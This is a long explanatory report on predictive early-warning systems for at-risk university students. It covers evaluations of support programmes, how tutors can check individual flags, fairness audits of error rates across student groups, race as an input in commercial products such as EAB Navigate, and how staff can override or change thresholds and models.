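*From prediction to impact* (Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a retention programme that ran from 2012 to 2014 with a combined enrolment of 11,160 students. A model using student records, online activity and assessment results identified 1,868 of them as at risk, and the programme offered learning and remedial support. The researchers found a small positive association between the support and staying enrolled when they used common statistical methods, but it disappeared when they used mixed-effects models, which can give individuals or groups their own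 starting points.

The change in the result shows how easily differences between students can look like the effect of a programme. For example, flagged students who respond to an offer of help may already be more committed than those who ignore it, and more likely to stay whether or not the help works. The mixed-effects models explained over 99% of the variation in the data, but a model with enough individual starting points can fit past records closely without identifying what made anyone stay. The changed result is a good reason to distrust the simpler estimate, but weaker evidence that the programme had no effect.

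The most favourable recent result comes from *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, a December 2025 preprint that evaluates support for 1,859 students at Massey University in New Zealand between 2022 and 2024. A model trained on 250,000 past records produced daily estimates of each student's chance of completing their qualification. A central support team, rather than lecturers, used these estimates to help decide whom to email, phone or text. Most students had one recorded case of support.

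Support was not assigned at random, so the researchers compared supported students with similar students who had not received it. They matched students only within the same programme and mode of study, and estimated each student's chance of being offered support from characteristics such as age, earlier grades and workload. They then chose up to two close matches for each supported student, giving most weight to the model's prediction in the month before the contact.

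Matching on that month's prediction was important because some students stop studying without telling the university. A student the team contacts in August is usually still taking part, while an unsupported student on the same course may have given up in May and still be on the register. Comparing the two would make the support look more effective than it was. A student who had stopped studying would usually have a very low predicted chance of completing, so the matching should exclude most such pairs.

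Finally, the researchers adjusted for remaining differences with a method that gives a sound estimate if either their model of who received support or their model of the results is correct, provided that no important difference between the groups is missing from the data. The table shows the main results:

| Outcome | Supported students compared with matched students | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
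| Courses failed that year | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| Courses passed that year | +0.61 | −0.45 to +1.60 |
| Share of courses passed that year | +12.8 points | −1.6 to +26.6 |
| Average grade since enrolment | +8.8 points | +2.7 to +14.0 |
| Courses failed since enrolment | −3.60 | −5.31 to −1.92 |
| Share of qualification completed | +7.9 points | −1.4 to +17.6 |

The fall in failures that year is large, at 78 fewer failed courses per 100 students supported. The intervals for courses passed and progress towards a qualification include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on either.

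The cumulative results cast doubt on the matching. Supported students had failed 3.60 fewer courses than their matches since enrolment, but only 0.78 fewer during the year of support. The remaining gap of about 2.8 courses must largely come from earlier years, before most supported students had received any help. Only 78 of the 1,859 students had support in more than one year, too few to account for the gap. The researchers interpret the cumulative results as a benefit of the support, but it is more likely that the supported students had stronger records to begin with. If so, part of the 0.78 may also reflect that earlier difference.

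The researchers tested how strong a hidden difference between students would have to be to explain their result. They report that the reduction in failures that year would remain significant even if an unmeasured factor made one student's odds of receiving support 2.5 times those of the other student in a matched pair. This makes small hidden differences a less likely explanation, but it does not explain the gap in earlier failures. The study also leaves out many first-year students, who had no academic history to match on, and counts everything from one text message to extended guidance as support. One of the three authors had built the model and another worked in student services, so an independent replication would be valuable.

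Other evaluations have also had positive results, but with different weaknesses. The Massey paper describes a randomised trial at the Open University, published in 2020, in which students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing were more likely to stay if they received motivational contact. Random assignment makes this much better evidence that contact can help. But both groups came from the same band of predictions, so the trial does not show that a model is better than a tutor at choosing which students to contact.

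The same paper summarises a 2025 evaluation by Alalawi and colleagues of a system at the University of Newcastle in Australia that combines predictions with action by staff. More students passed with the system, but average marks and withdrawals did not differ significantly. The evaluation compared a 2021 cohort with a 2019 cohort, so the pandemic may have affected the result. In *Learning analytics (post-entry)*, TASO, a British centre for evidence on university access and student success, rates learning analytics as having a "small positive impact" on behaviour and outcomes and describes the evidence as "emerging". The rating covers learning analytics in general, not just predictions passed to staff.

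### When counsellors received the predictions

A Dutch experiment comes closest to testing whether predictions help staff support students. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022) reports a randomised field experiment at a large university, where an early-warning system gave student counsellors information about the risks facing individual first-year students. The system accurately predicted who was at risk, but counselling with its help did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance.

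The result shows that accurate predictions are not enough to produce a measurable improvement. Counselling may still be useful, and the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The counsellors may already have known who was struggling, as many of Olney's tutors believed they did. Or they may have learned who was at risk but not what to do about it. The researchers favour this second explanation, and suggest adding recommended counselling practices and feedback that students can act on.

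Course Signals, an older American system at Purdue University that sent warnings to teachers and students, had a similar difficulty. According to Olney and colleagues, the eight teachers interviewed for a 2011 study by Tanes and colleagues generally found it useful for telling students early where they stood. But none of them was confident about when to send messages or how to balance praise and criticism. Most of the messages told students how they were doing, which tells little to a student who already knows he is failing, and very few explained how to improve.

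Staff can also raise warnings themselves. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which alerts raised by instructors were associated with fewer withdrawals and higher grades, although this association cannot establish how much of the improvement the alerts caused. An instructor who raises an alert has usually seen something specific, such as a missing draft or a run of absences, and can tell the student or adviser what it was, which may make the alert more useful than a risk score.

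## How staff can question a prediction

A tutor can question one student's flag or the model that produces all the flags, and the two require different evidence. She can check a flag by looking at the student's work or talking to the student. Checking the model means comparing predictions with results for many students, and tutors seldom have that data. On the course of 400, half the flags are false alarms, so a tutor who finds one has learned nothing new about the model. A model with good test results can still be wrong about an individual student.

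### Checking one student's flag

Staff can check the data most quickly by comparing the student with the rest of the class. One student's lack of forum activity may have to do with that student, but if nobody has any, the software probably isn't recording it. In *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026) studied three computer science courses at two German universities. One course kept its slides and forum on an outside website, so the researchers had no record of who used them and left those indicators out. Software that entered zeros instead would have made all 148 participating students look inactive.

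The calendar can distort the data too. In the business mathematics course described earlier, Schwerter and colleagues measured how long before the deadline students first opened each exercise. The Christmas break added about three weeks to this interval in week 10, so the whole class seemed to be starting early.

Next, the tutor can ask what the student has been doing offline, and whether there is a harmless reason for a drop in recorded work. At one of the two universities in the three-course study, students needed a minimum number of points from exercises to sit the exam, and the instructor reported that they were more likely to stop submitting work once they had enough. A tutor could check the points total in a minute to see whether a student had given up or had already qualified for the exam.

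A student's life outside the course is harder to check. Morales Tirado and colleagues cite personal struggles, cultural differences and family obligations as examples of what these systems often fail to account for. Such circumstances can also put an unflagged student at risk, so a tutor who hears of a bereavement should not be reassured by a green mark.

New information should change the tutor's mind more when it is much more common among students who pass than among students who fail, or the reverse. Suppose a flagged student has handed in every paper worksheet, which the model's data do not include. Of the 40 flagged students who will fail, 5 have handed in every worksheet, compared with 25 of the 40 who will pass. Only 5 of these 30 students will fail, so this student's risk is about 17% instead of 50%. If 20 students in each group had handed in every worksheet, the risk would still be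 50%. A tutor won't have these counts, but she can ask whether a student who is going to fail would be just as likely to have handed in all the worksheets. As with Hana's click graph, she should not count anything that the model has already used.

Finally, the score may be out of date. One version of the models in the three-course study summarised each indicator by its average and spread over all the weeks so far. By week 8, a student who did no exercises for four weeks and then all of them for four weeks would have the same average (50%) and spread as a student who did the reverse, so these figures cannot separate a student who has recovered from one who has stopped working. A second version summarised weeks 1 to 4 separately, which would distinguish the two students, but it made little difference to overall accuracy.

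Some scores hardly change during a term. The company EAB built a model for the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee to predict whether students would return the next term (*Student Success Predictive Model Report*, 2020). The inputs include high-school record, type of admission, past grades and the number of credits a student is attempting. None of them records coursework or attendance during the term. A student who starts attending every class in October will therefore have much the same score until the grades arrive, although the tutor will have known about the change long before then.

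### When a model stops fitting a course

Redesigning a course can change what its activity data mean. If a lecturer makes optional exercises compulsory, nearly everyone will do them, so doing them will no longer distinguish the students who are likely to pass. In the three computing courses, most students completed the exercises that earned a reward. At one university, only about 10–18% did the optional ones. A model trained on data from optional exercises could easily make wrong predictions from the same clicks in a compulsory set.

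The three courses also show what happens when a university borrows a model from elsewhere. The researchers counted students as at risk if their exam grade was 3.7 or worse, which means a fail or a narrow pass:

| Course | Students in study | At risk | Reward for exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science, University A | 137 | 62% | Bonus points for the exam |
| Logic, University A | 104 | 56% | Bonus points for the exam |
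| Logic, University B | 148 | 14% | Permission to sit the exam |

They trained models on University A's logic course and tested them on the other two courses. On the logic course, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00. Elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of less useful inputs, had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.81. On University A's other course, the elastic net did moderately well early and late in the term but was close to guessing in the middle. On University B's course, all the models were generally close to guessing, and the random forest no longer had an advantage.

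The near-perfect figures probably overstated the random forest's accuracy even on its own course, because the researchers had too few students to set aside a large group for testing. Staff who are told that a model is 95% accurate can ask which students it was tested on.

The transferred models also overestimated risk at University B. A model that flagged 56% of the 148 students there, in line with the course it came from, would flag 83 when only about 21 were at risk, so at least 62 of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers rescaled the probabilities, but they were still too high. Moving the threshold to match University B's actual share of at-risk students helped more, although nobody knows that share until after the exam.

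With three courses from one term, the study cannot show which difference between them made the models transfer poorly. University B's rule about exam points may have kept some weak students out of the exam, which would help explain the 14%. Models can also transfer poorly between courses at the same university. Schwerter and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Conijn and colleagues that found this across 17 courses at one institution. The business mathematics model did benefit from the previous year's data, but little except the students had changed. A lecturer who changes the materials or the grading can reasonably ask for a new test of the model.

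Using a model can also distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose 100 students ignore the exercises for the first three weeks, and 50 of them would fail without help. Tutors contact all 100, and 20 of the 50 pass as a result, leaving 30 failures. When the university retrains the model on that year's results, ignoring the exercises appears to carry only a 30% risk of failure. If the threshold for flagging a student is 40%, the new model won't flag students who ignore the exercises the next year, so tutors won't contact them and 50 in every 100 will fail.

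Analysts can allow for this only if staff have recorded whom they helped and when. The problem may already affect commercial models. EAB began using machine learning to score students in 2015, according to its *Navigate360 FAQ* (2025), and the Milwaukee model was trained on data from students who entered between 2006 and 2018. If the university was using EAB's earlier scores by then, some of those students may have stayed because an adviser acted on their scores.

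### Auditing the course of 400

An audit systematically checks a model's errors across many students, including how those errors differ between groups. Suppose the course of 400 has 300 students in Group A and 100 in Group B. Group A could be students without jobs and Group B students with jobs, or the groups could be students from different ethnic backgrounds.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole course |
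|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Will fail | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Flags | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| False alarms | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Missed students | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The model finds the same share of failing students in both groups:

Group A: 24 / 36 = 67%

Group B: 16 / 24 = 67%

A university that checked only this would conclude that the model treats the groups equally. The false-alarm rates, calculated from the students who will pass, are very different:

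Group A: 16 / (300 − 36) = 16 / 264 = 6%

Group B: 24 / (100 − 24) = 24 / 76 = 32%

The system flags nearly a third of the Group B students who would pass. Its flags are also less reliable in Group B, where 16 of 40 (40%) are correct, compared with 24 of 40 (60%) in Group A.

The model is worse at telling which students will fail in Group B than in Group A. Group B's higher failure rate (24%, compared with 12%) does not explain this, because a higher failure rate should make flags correct more often. If Group B had the same false-alarm rate as Group A, it would have about 5 false alarms instead of 24, and 16 of its 21 flags would be correct.

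Even with that improved model, about three-quarters of flags would be correct in Group B and 60% in Group A. When failure rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that finds some of the failing students cannot equalise all three of the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of correct flags. The university has to decide which matters most. Unequal false-alarm rates are especially harmful if advisers tell flagged students to choose an easier degree.

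A tutor with 25 students could not discover any of this from her own class. If the class had the same mix as the course, about six students would be from Group B, and five of them would pass. There is about a 50% chance that the model would wrongly flag at least two of those five. If its false alarm rate were the same for both groups, there would still be an 11% chance of this, so about two tutors on a course with 16 such classes would see the same pattern. The tutor may also not know which students belong to which group, particularly if the groups depend on disability or family income.

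A course leader with all 400 results could do the audit, as could the university's data office or the vendor. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would be roughly 3–9% in Group A and 21–42% in Group B, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With a smaller group or a smaller difference, the audit would need several years of results. Individual tutors can still contribute by reporting which flags they found to be wrong and why. If 16 tutors all describe students with evening jobs, for example, the auditor has a group to check.

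### Errors in predicting who will graduate

Researchers have found unequal errors of this kind in models that predict whether American students will graduate. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. They trained four common types of model on 27 inputs, including school grades, demographic characteristics and family circumstances, to predict which of those who attended four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. The models were right about 77% of the time. The table shows the errors of one of them, a random forest:

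| Group | False alarms among students who graduated | Missed students among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

(The paper treats graduation as the positive result, so it calls a false alarm a "false negative".)

The predictions were more likely to wrongly flag Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, and much more likely to miss White and Asian students who did not. If a college used the predictions to offer tutoring, many White and Asian students who needed it would go without. Using them to decide whom to admit would mainly harm capable Black and Hispanic applicants.

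Part of the pattern probably reflects graduation rates in the data, which were 72% for White students and 56% for Black students. When the inputs leave a student's result unclear, a model tends to predict the more common outcome for similar students. Education Week (2024) reports another reason from the same study, which is that low college entrance test scores are a less accurate guide to whether Black and Hispanic students will earn a degree.

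The researchers also tried four ways of making the predictions fairer. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups during training barely helped. The most effective method, which built a fairness requirement into the training, reduced the differences but did not remove them.

Universities were not using these models, which had no record of what students did once they reached college. A model with current grades might make different errors. Gándara and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues that compared several sources of data, including institutional records, surveys and clicks. Every source except clicks produced more false alarms for at least one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and international students). That is a point in favour of using clicks, although they can still mislead staff about students who work offline.

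### Race as an input

The Markup, an American news site, investigated EAB's commercial software Navigate in 2021. More than 500 schools used Navigate, which showed advisers whether each student was at high, moderate or low risk of dropping out. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) summarises reporter Todd Feathers's findings from documents and data from large public universities. Several universities used race as an input, and their software labelled Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of White students.

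These figures show how many students the software labelled, but not how often the labels were wrong. In the audit example, the model flags 40% of Group B and 13% of Group A, but these percentages alone are not enough to calculate the false-alarm rates. The Markup had good reason to be concerned, but a university would need to compare the labels with what happened to the students to know whether the error rates differed between groups.

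A feature called Major Explorer showed advisers how a student's risk might fall if the student changed subject, and faculty told The Markup that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students into "easier" majors. The Milwaukee model used the average success of students in the same major as an input, so moving to a major with a better average could improve a student's score even if the student was no better suited to it. EAB warned in its report that the inputs did not imply causes and advised against acting on individual inputs without other evidence. Advisers can easily forget this warning when they are using a screen designed for comparing majors.

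The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. The University of Massachusetts Amherst seemed to have hidden the scores from some users, though one professor could still see them. The University of Houston changed nothing. EAB said that universities had different views on demographic data and that it was reviewing the use of that data with them. An EAB executive had earlier said that universities chose the inputs, and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and prompt action.

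Removing race from a model may make little difference. Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America, told The Markup that a model can infer race from combinations of postcode, high school and family income. Fleischman (2021) reported on what was then the largest audit of a college AI system, which found no evidence that removing protected characteristics made predictions fairer or more accurate. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) concluded that leaving out race and ethnicity adds no notable bias and may improve fairness. It also found that ordinary logistic regression tended to be fairer than a more complex model designed for fairness, particularly when it used scores from the ACT, an admissions test. The company that sells the test published the study, so independent confirmation would be useful.

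A university still has to audit its model after removing race from it, and it has to keep a record of students' race for the auditor.

### What staff need to know

With five pieces of information, a lecturer can ask specific questions about a model:

| Information | A question it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Error rates at the threshold in use, for each group | How many students on my list would pass anyway? |
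| Training population | Did the model learn from students and courses like mine? |
| Inputs, and the outcome they predict | Does the model know about work done on paper? |
| Date of the last validation | Has anyone tested it since I changed the assessments? |
| A named contact who must answer | Who will find out why all my part-time students are red? |

Staff should see a model's error rates as numbers of students. EAB's Milwaukee report says that contacting the 25% of students at highest predicted risk would reach 47% of those who would leave before the next term, while a perfect list of the same size would reach 98%. The 98% figure implies that about 255 in every 1,000 students left. A list of 250 would therefore include about 120 leavers and 130 false alarms, and miss about 135 leavers. A list based only on grade averages would find about 89 leavers. An adviser can use these numbers far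 more easily than the report's assurance that the model "can be used confidently".

The report does well on some of the other items. It gives the years the training population entered the university, lists the inputs and defines the outcome. It also tests the model separately on transfer students, by number of credits and on two bands of grades. It does not test the model separately by race, although race was a "high impact" input for new students, meaning it accounted for more than 5% of the variation in their scores.

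A report to the university does not necessarily reach its teachers. EAB dated this report August 2020. In March 2021, representatives of Milwaukee and two other universities told The Markup that they did not know exactly how the model weighed race. They could not have learned this from the report, which ranks race as important without giving its weight. Faculty and advisers knew even less, because they were rarely, if ever, told how the scores were calculated or trained to interpret them.

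Staff need someone to contact because a document won't cover every question about a particular course. The Open University's *Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education Institutions* (2024) recommends giving users a way to ask questions, defining who is responsible for what, and checking regularly for changes in the data. It does not set a deadline for replies, and it reports a significant lack of real examples of universities putting such principles into practice. Its recommendations do not determine whether staff have a legal right to an answer.

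### Closed products

British university planners have made similar complaints about products from outside suppliers. The Open University's *Embedding Responsible AI in Learning Analytics* (2024) reports a poll from a November 2024 conference of HESPA, the association for higher education planners. Some respondents saw third-party tools as "black-boxes" that were difficult to understand. One complained that "reliability, accuracy and usefulness have not been proven", and another said it was unclear when and how much the predictors counted.

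The poll had only 28 participants, who could skip questions, while HESPA covers 153 institutions. Of the 18 participants who gave their role, three worked in teaching and student success. The 61% who said their institution used learning analytics would be 17 people if all 28 answered that question. The poll shows what some planners object to, but not how common these objections are, and it provides very little evidence about lecturers.

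Vendors have a commercial reason to keep some details private, since a competitor could presumably copy a full specification. EAB's Milwaukee report lists the inputs but describes the way it combines some of them as "proprietary". The report also warns that the models are complicated and that individual inputs need cautious interpretation. Advisers could mistake weights for causes, so it is fair not to give them a list of weights without explanation. Vendors have little reason to withhold error rates, however, because these reveal almost nothing about how a model was built.

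Vendors also dispute that their products are closed. EAB says it gives each institution a customised report on the model's accuracy and inputs whenever it refreshes the model. Its *8 Essential Predictive Models for Higher Ed* advises institutions to choose a vendor that lets them examine and discuss the variables and methods. *3 Questions to Ask to Mitigate Bias in Predictive Modeling*, from its competitor Civitas Learning, says that Civitas models use current behaviour and each institution's own data instead of relying on static demographic information. That should help with transfer between universities, but the German results suggest that a model can also fail on another course at the same university.

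A university that wants to know more can ask for specific documents. Feathers (*Student Success Collaborative predictive model report (Texas Tech University)*) used a public-records law to request EAB's model reports, threshold reports and any analysis of how effects differed between groups for his investigation. A lecturer could ask the university's data office for the same documents.

University staff can also do the most important check, filling in the table for Groups A and B, without the vendor's formula. The university knows which students the software flagged, which of them passed and, for many characteristics, which groups they belong to. Staff can do the check as long as the university has kept the original flags and the contract allows the analysis.

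## Overriding a prediction and changing the system

A tutor who checks a flag and finds it wrong can ignore it. But the student's score stays the same, as do the scores of other students for whom the model makes the same mistake. Somebody has to change the system to correct them. Staff can have several levels of control, which differ mainly in how many people each affects.

### Six levels of control

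Suppose Hana's risk score of 60% is too high because she does her exercises on paper and the software enters zero for them.

| Level of control | Hana | Later students | Other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the flag | Gets no email but stays red | No change | Still see a red mark |
| Recording a different judgement | Gets no email, and the reason is on file | No change until someone uses the records | Can read the reason |
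| Correcting the data | Her score falls | No change unless someone also fixes how the software records paper work | See the corrected score |
| Moving the threshold | Keeps her score but may lose her flag | More or fewer flags | Get a longer or shorter list if they share the threshold |
| Choosing inputs or rules | Her score stops depending on online exercises | The same | The same, if they share the model |
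| Changing the model | Her score may rise or fall | Any score may change | Any score may change |

The first two levels are overrides and the other four are modifications. Ignoring a flag takes the least effort but leaves no record, so nobody can later tell whether the tutor disagreed or never opened the dashboard. If the tutor records her judgement, the data team can compare it with Hana's exam result.

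Changing the system can help or harm more students than overriding a single prediction. Raising the threshold to 65% would clear Hana's flag, but it would also clear the flag of a student at 62% who has stopped working. Removing online exercises from the model would help students who work on paper, but teachers whose students do the exercises online would lose a useful indicator. If the university retrains or replaces the model, it has to validate the new one before staff rely on it.

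### What a threshold does to the list

Marbouti, Diefes-Dux and Strobel (2015), in *Building Course-Specific Regression-Based Models to Identify At-Risk Students*, show how much can depend on the threshold. They trained a logistic regression on about 1,700 first-year engineering students at an American university and tested it on a similar number from the following year. The model estimated each student's probability of passing, which meant getting at least a C. After two weeks it used only homework and quiz averages, which are fractions between 0 and 1 in this formula:

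z = 4.06 × homework + 2.73 × quizzes − 2.23

The researchers first flagged students whose probability of passing was below 50%. A student whose homework and quiz averages were equal would be flagged only if they were below about 33%. At this cut-off, the model was 93% accurate overall but flagged only 24% of the students who failed. Because 92% of students had passed in the training year, the researchers raised the cut-off to 92%, which would flag the same student at any average below about 69%. The model then flagged 79% of the students who failed, but its overall accuracy fell to 77%.

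Assuming 8% of students failed in the second year, as in the first, the list grew from roughly 50 names to 470. About two-thirds of the flags on the short list were right, compared with fewer than a quarter on the long one.

The best threshold also depends on the date. Students at this university could drop the course without a mark on their record only until the start of week 3, so a student the model missed in week 2 lost that chance. By week 9 the model also had an exam score, and it already identified 83% of the failing students at the original threshold.

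### Course Signals

Lecturers using Purdue's Course Signals ran its model by hand to get a red, yellow or green light for each student, as Ferguson (2016) explains in *Course Signals*. They could run it several times a term, starting in the second week, and could write the email for each risk group. Courses did not have to use the system.

Neither Ferguson nor the developers' account describes a way for lecturers to change the weights or the boundaries between colours. According to Marbouti and colleagues, Purdue built one model from data on more than 600 courses in 75 departments and used it for all courses. They argue that using a single model saves money but makes predictions less accurate, because courses assess students so differently.

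The system did make some allowance for these differences. The e-Literate blog post *instructure dig and student early warning systems* explains that the system compared students with their class average because instructors used the course website in different ways. If a course had no online discussions, not posting would not count against a student. This would not have helped Hana, because most of her classmates do the exercises online.

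Lecturers used their control less often than the developers wanted. In a 2012 article for EDUCAUSE, the developers reported an average of 2.3 interventions, compared with 4.8 to 6.2 in the courses they considered successful. They attributed the low average to heavy workloads. More messages may help, but lecturers who send more messages probably also support their students in other ways.

The article also reports that 93% of students who had taken at least two Course Signals courses were retained after four years, compared with 69% of those who had taken none. Ferguson notes that critics have disputed the system's retention claims. The comparison is flawed because students who leave after one term have little chance to take a second Course Signals course, so the group with two or more courses excludes many early dropouts.

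### Rules that lecturers write themselves

The Student Relationship Engagement System (SRES) gives lecturers far more control because they write the rules. Two academics at the University of Sydney, who coordinated first-year courses of 1,000 to 2,000 students, started it in 2012. Vigentini, Kondo and colleagues (2017) write in *Recipes for institutional adoption of a teacher-driven learning analytics tool* that the SRES "shuns predictive algorithms" and instead uses small amounts of data that teachers find meaningful, such as attendance, interim marks and tutors' comments. According to the University of Sydney's *Personalising learning support using the SRES*, course coordinators use their judgement to choose the data, then build filters to select students to email or text.

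OnTask, a free open-source tool that took many of its ideas from SRES, works in a similar way. The University of Technology Sydney describes its rules as "if-this-then-that". A lecturer loads a table with one row for each student and writes a message whose paragraphs appear only for students who meet certain conditions, as OnTask's documentation explains. For Hana's course, the lecturer might write these rules:

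- If the student has handed in fewer than two of the four worksheets, online or on paper, include a paragraph about where to get help.
- If the student's quiz average is below 50%, include the time of the revision class.
- If neither applies, include a sentence of encouragement.

Hana would get the encouragement. If the lecturer sets a fifth worksheet, she can change the first rule the same afternoon, and she can tell any student exactly why they received a particular paragraph. She can also combine her own rules with a model, whose risk score could be another column in the table. *OnTask* (Pardo, Bartimote and colleagues, 2018) mentions hybrid approaches in which instructors interpret an algorithm's output and choose what to do.

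These rules still rest on assumptions about who needs help. A cut-off of two worksheets produces false alarms and misses some students, as a model does, and the lecturer may not know how many. She could find out by applying the rule to last year's spreadsheet and counting how many of the students it selects later failed.

SRES spread mainly through recommendations between colleagues. *Empowering instructors through customizable collection and analyses of actionable information* (Liu, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reported its use in 58 courses, and a year later Vigentini and colleagues reported over 100. Lecturers kept using it even though they had to transfer enrolments and marks by hand for years, which was their most common complaint. They reported better attendance and fewer dropouts, but these were their own impressions. The growth is good evidence that lecturers value this kind of control,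 but not that their rules identify the right students.

### Changing a dashboard while using it

Most lecturers cannot reprogram a dashboard, but they can ask its developers to. *Designing a Human-Centred Learning Analytics Dashboard In-Use* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2024) follows five nursing teachers at an Australian university who asked for changes during a course in 2023. Students practised in groups of four on a simulated patient while wearing microphones and position sensors. The dashboard charted each session so that teachers could lead a discussion afterwards, but it did not predict risk. A language model sorted what the students said into six types of communication, and one chart showed which types occurred together.

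The researchers asked the teachers for comments at the end of each day, and a developer released changes as early as the next day. After the first 16 of 56 sessions, the chart showed four types of communication instead of six. The teachers had found "handover" and "sharing information" distracting or redundant. The developer also removed a page for previewing charts before students saw them. The teachers had asked for this page during the design, but in class it slowed them down.

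The simplified charts, with only four types, looked very similar from team to team, which Alfredo and colleagues acknowledge was a problem. Such charts give a teacher little help in discussing how a particular team communicated. The five teachers had also worked with the research team for three years, and few lecturers can expect a new version of their software overnight.

The interviews also suggest that universities should be careful about treating overrides as corrections. One teacher said that if a discussion was distressing students, she might blame the technology for misinterpreting what happened. She may have been right to put the students first, but a data team that took her remark at face value would record an error the system hadn't made.

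### An instructor helps choose the inputs

Duan, Bo and colleagues, in *Towards Transparent and Trustworthy Prediction of Student Learning Achievement*, involved an instructor in building the model. They trained four models to predict final exam marks, using data from 131 students on a 2021 computing course at an American university. They then used SHAP to show the course instructor how each input affected the predictions.

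The instructor was not surprised that spending longer on the exercises usually lowered the predicted mark, since strong students often finish faster. But in three of the four models, a higher exercise score also lowered it, which he could not accept. The researchers found that exercise scores barely differed between strong and weak students. Students with exam marks of 91–100 averaged 382 points on the exercises, and those with marks of 51–60 averaged 380. The researchers and the instructor replaced the exercise score and the time spent with a single input, points per minute.

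| Model | Average error before (marks) | Average error after (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 7.74 | 7.54 |
| Random forest | 8.37 | 7.50 |
| Linear model trained by gradient descent | 8.22 | 8.03 |
| Support vector regression | 9.96 | 9.99 |

Three of the models improved, each by less than one mark, and the test group had only about 39 students. The researchers had also used the test group to choose the original inputs, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

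The instructor was right to be suspicious of the exercise score, but partly for the wrong reason. He doubted that exercise scores could harm exam performance. The models showed only that the two were associated, not that one caused the other.

The new input satisfied him, but it may have a more serious flaw. The five students with exam marks of 50 or below averaged 293 points in 200 minutes, or about 1.5 points a minute. The top group averaged 382 points in 295 minutes, or about 1.3 points a minute. The weakest students therefore look more efficient than the top group, although their earlier exam marks might still show that they need help. Points per minute could also count against students who work slowly because of a disability. Instructors can notice things in a model that its developers miss, but someone still has to test the instructors' suggested changes on different kinds of student.

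### Current commercial products

It is harder to establish what current commercial products let a lecturer change. Ellucian sold Course Signals to other universities, and Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope* named Blackboard's Retention Center and Desire2Learn's Student Success System as products with many of the same features. The university can set thresholds on the vendor-run platforms described earlier, and EAB has said that its customers choose the inputs. The institution makes both choices, and an individual lecturer may have no say in either.

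Purdue now also has alerts that do not need a prediction. Purdue University's *Brightspace Academic Alerts Faculty Guide 2026* (2026) explains how instructors submit alerts themselves through the learning management system. They can recommend that a student seek academic help or withdraw from the course, or they can send praise. Because instructors decide who receives an alert, there is no prediction to override.

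Before buying a product, a university could ask the vendor to log in with an ordinary lecturer's account and try to clear a flag, correct a record and change a threshold. This would be better evidence than a general assurance that staff remain in control.

### When clearing flags pays

Suppose staff on the 400-student course clear 30 of the 80 flags after looking at the students' work. Of these 30 flags, 22 are false alarms and 8 are correct.

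| | Following every flag | After clearing 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Students contacted | 80 | 50 |
| Will fail | 40 | 32 |
| Will pass | 40 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 64% |
| Share of failing students found | 67% | 53% |

Staff are right about 22 of the 30 flags they clear, or 73%. Overall accuracy also rises, from 85% to 88.5%. But eight more students who need help will not hear from anyone. The overrides are worthwhile only if

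8 × cost of missing a student < 22 × cost of a wasted contact

so missing a student has to cost less than 22 / 8 = 2.75 times as much as a wasted contact. If the contact is an email, missing a student almost certainly costs more than that.

Checking students' coursework saves staff time only if each contact with a student takes long enough. If each contact takes 20 minutes, clearing 30 flags saves ten hours, but checking the coursework of all 80 students for ten minutes each takes more than 13. Fewer students would also pass. In the earlier example, one in six contacts with a failing student led to a pass, so missing eight failing students loses about 1.3 passes. Checking makes more sense if each contact is an hour-long appointment, because clearing 30 flags then saves 30 hours.

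Staff can also override the system by contacting students it did not flag. Suppose they contact 12 such students as well, six of whom would otherwise fail. Staff now contact 62 students and find 38 of the 60 who will fail, or 63%. Compared with following every flag, they miss two more students but make 16 fewer wasted contacts. Together, these overrides are worthwhile if missing a student is less than eight times as bad as a wasted contact. This makes them much easier to justify than only clearing flags.

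The university should also check whether the model could have shortened the list just as well by itself, since raising the threshold until only 50 students are flagged takes no staff time. The staff cleared 30 flags and kept 32 correct ones. If 35 of the 50 students flagged at the higher threshold will fail, the model alone does better than the staff. If only 28 will fail, the staff's judgement has improved on the model's predictions.

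### Do people correct the right predictions?

No published study appears to have compared university teachers' forecasts of their own students' results with a model's forecasts for the same students. Marbouti and colleagues do give a reason to doubt one common method, estimating a student's final grade early in the term from the syllabus weights. In their engineering course, attendance counted for 5% of the grade and quizzes for 10%, yet in week 4 attendance had the larger weight in the model. But they did not test lecturers' forecasts, and lecturers usually know things about their students besides their marks so far.

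The most encouraging evidence comes from child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers at an American hotline who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call itself, much as a tutor may have a student's worksheets.

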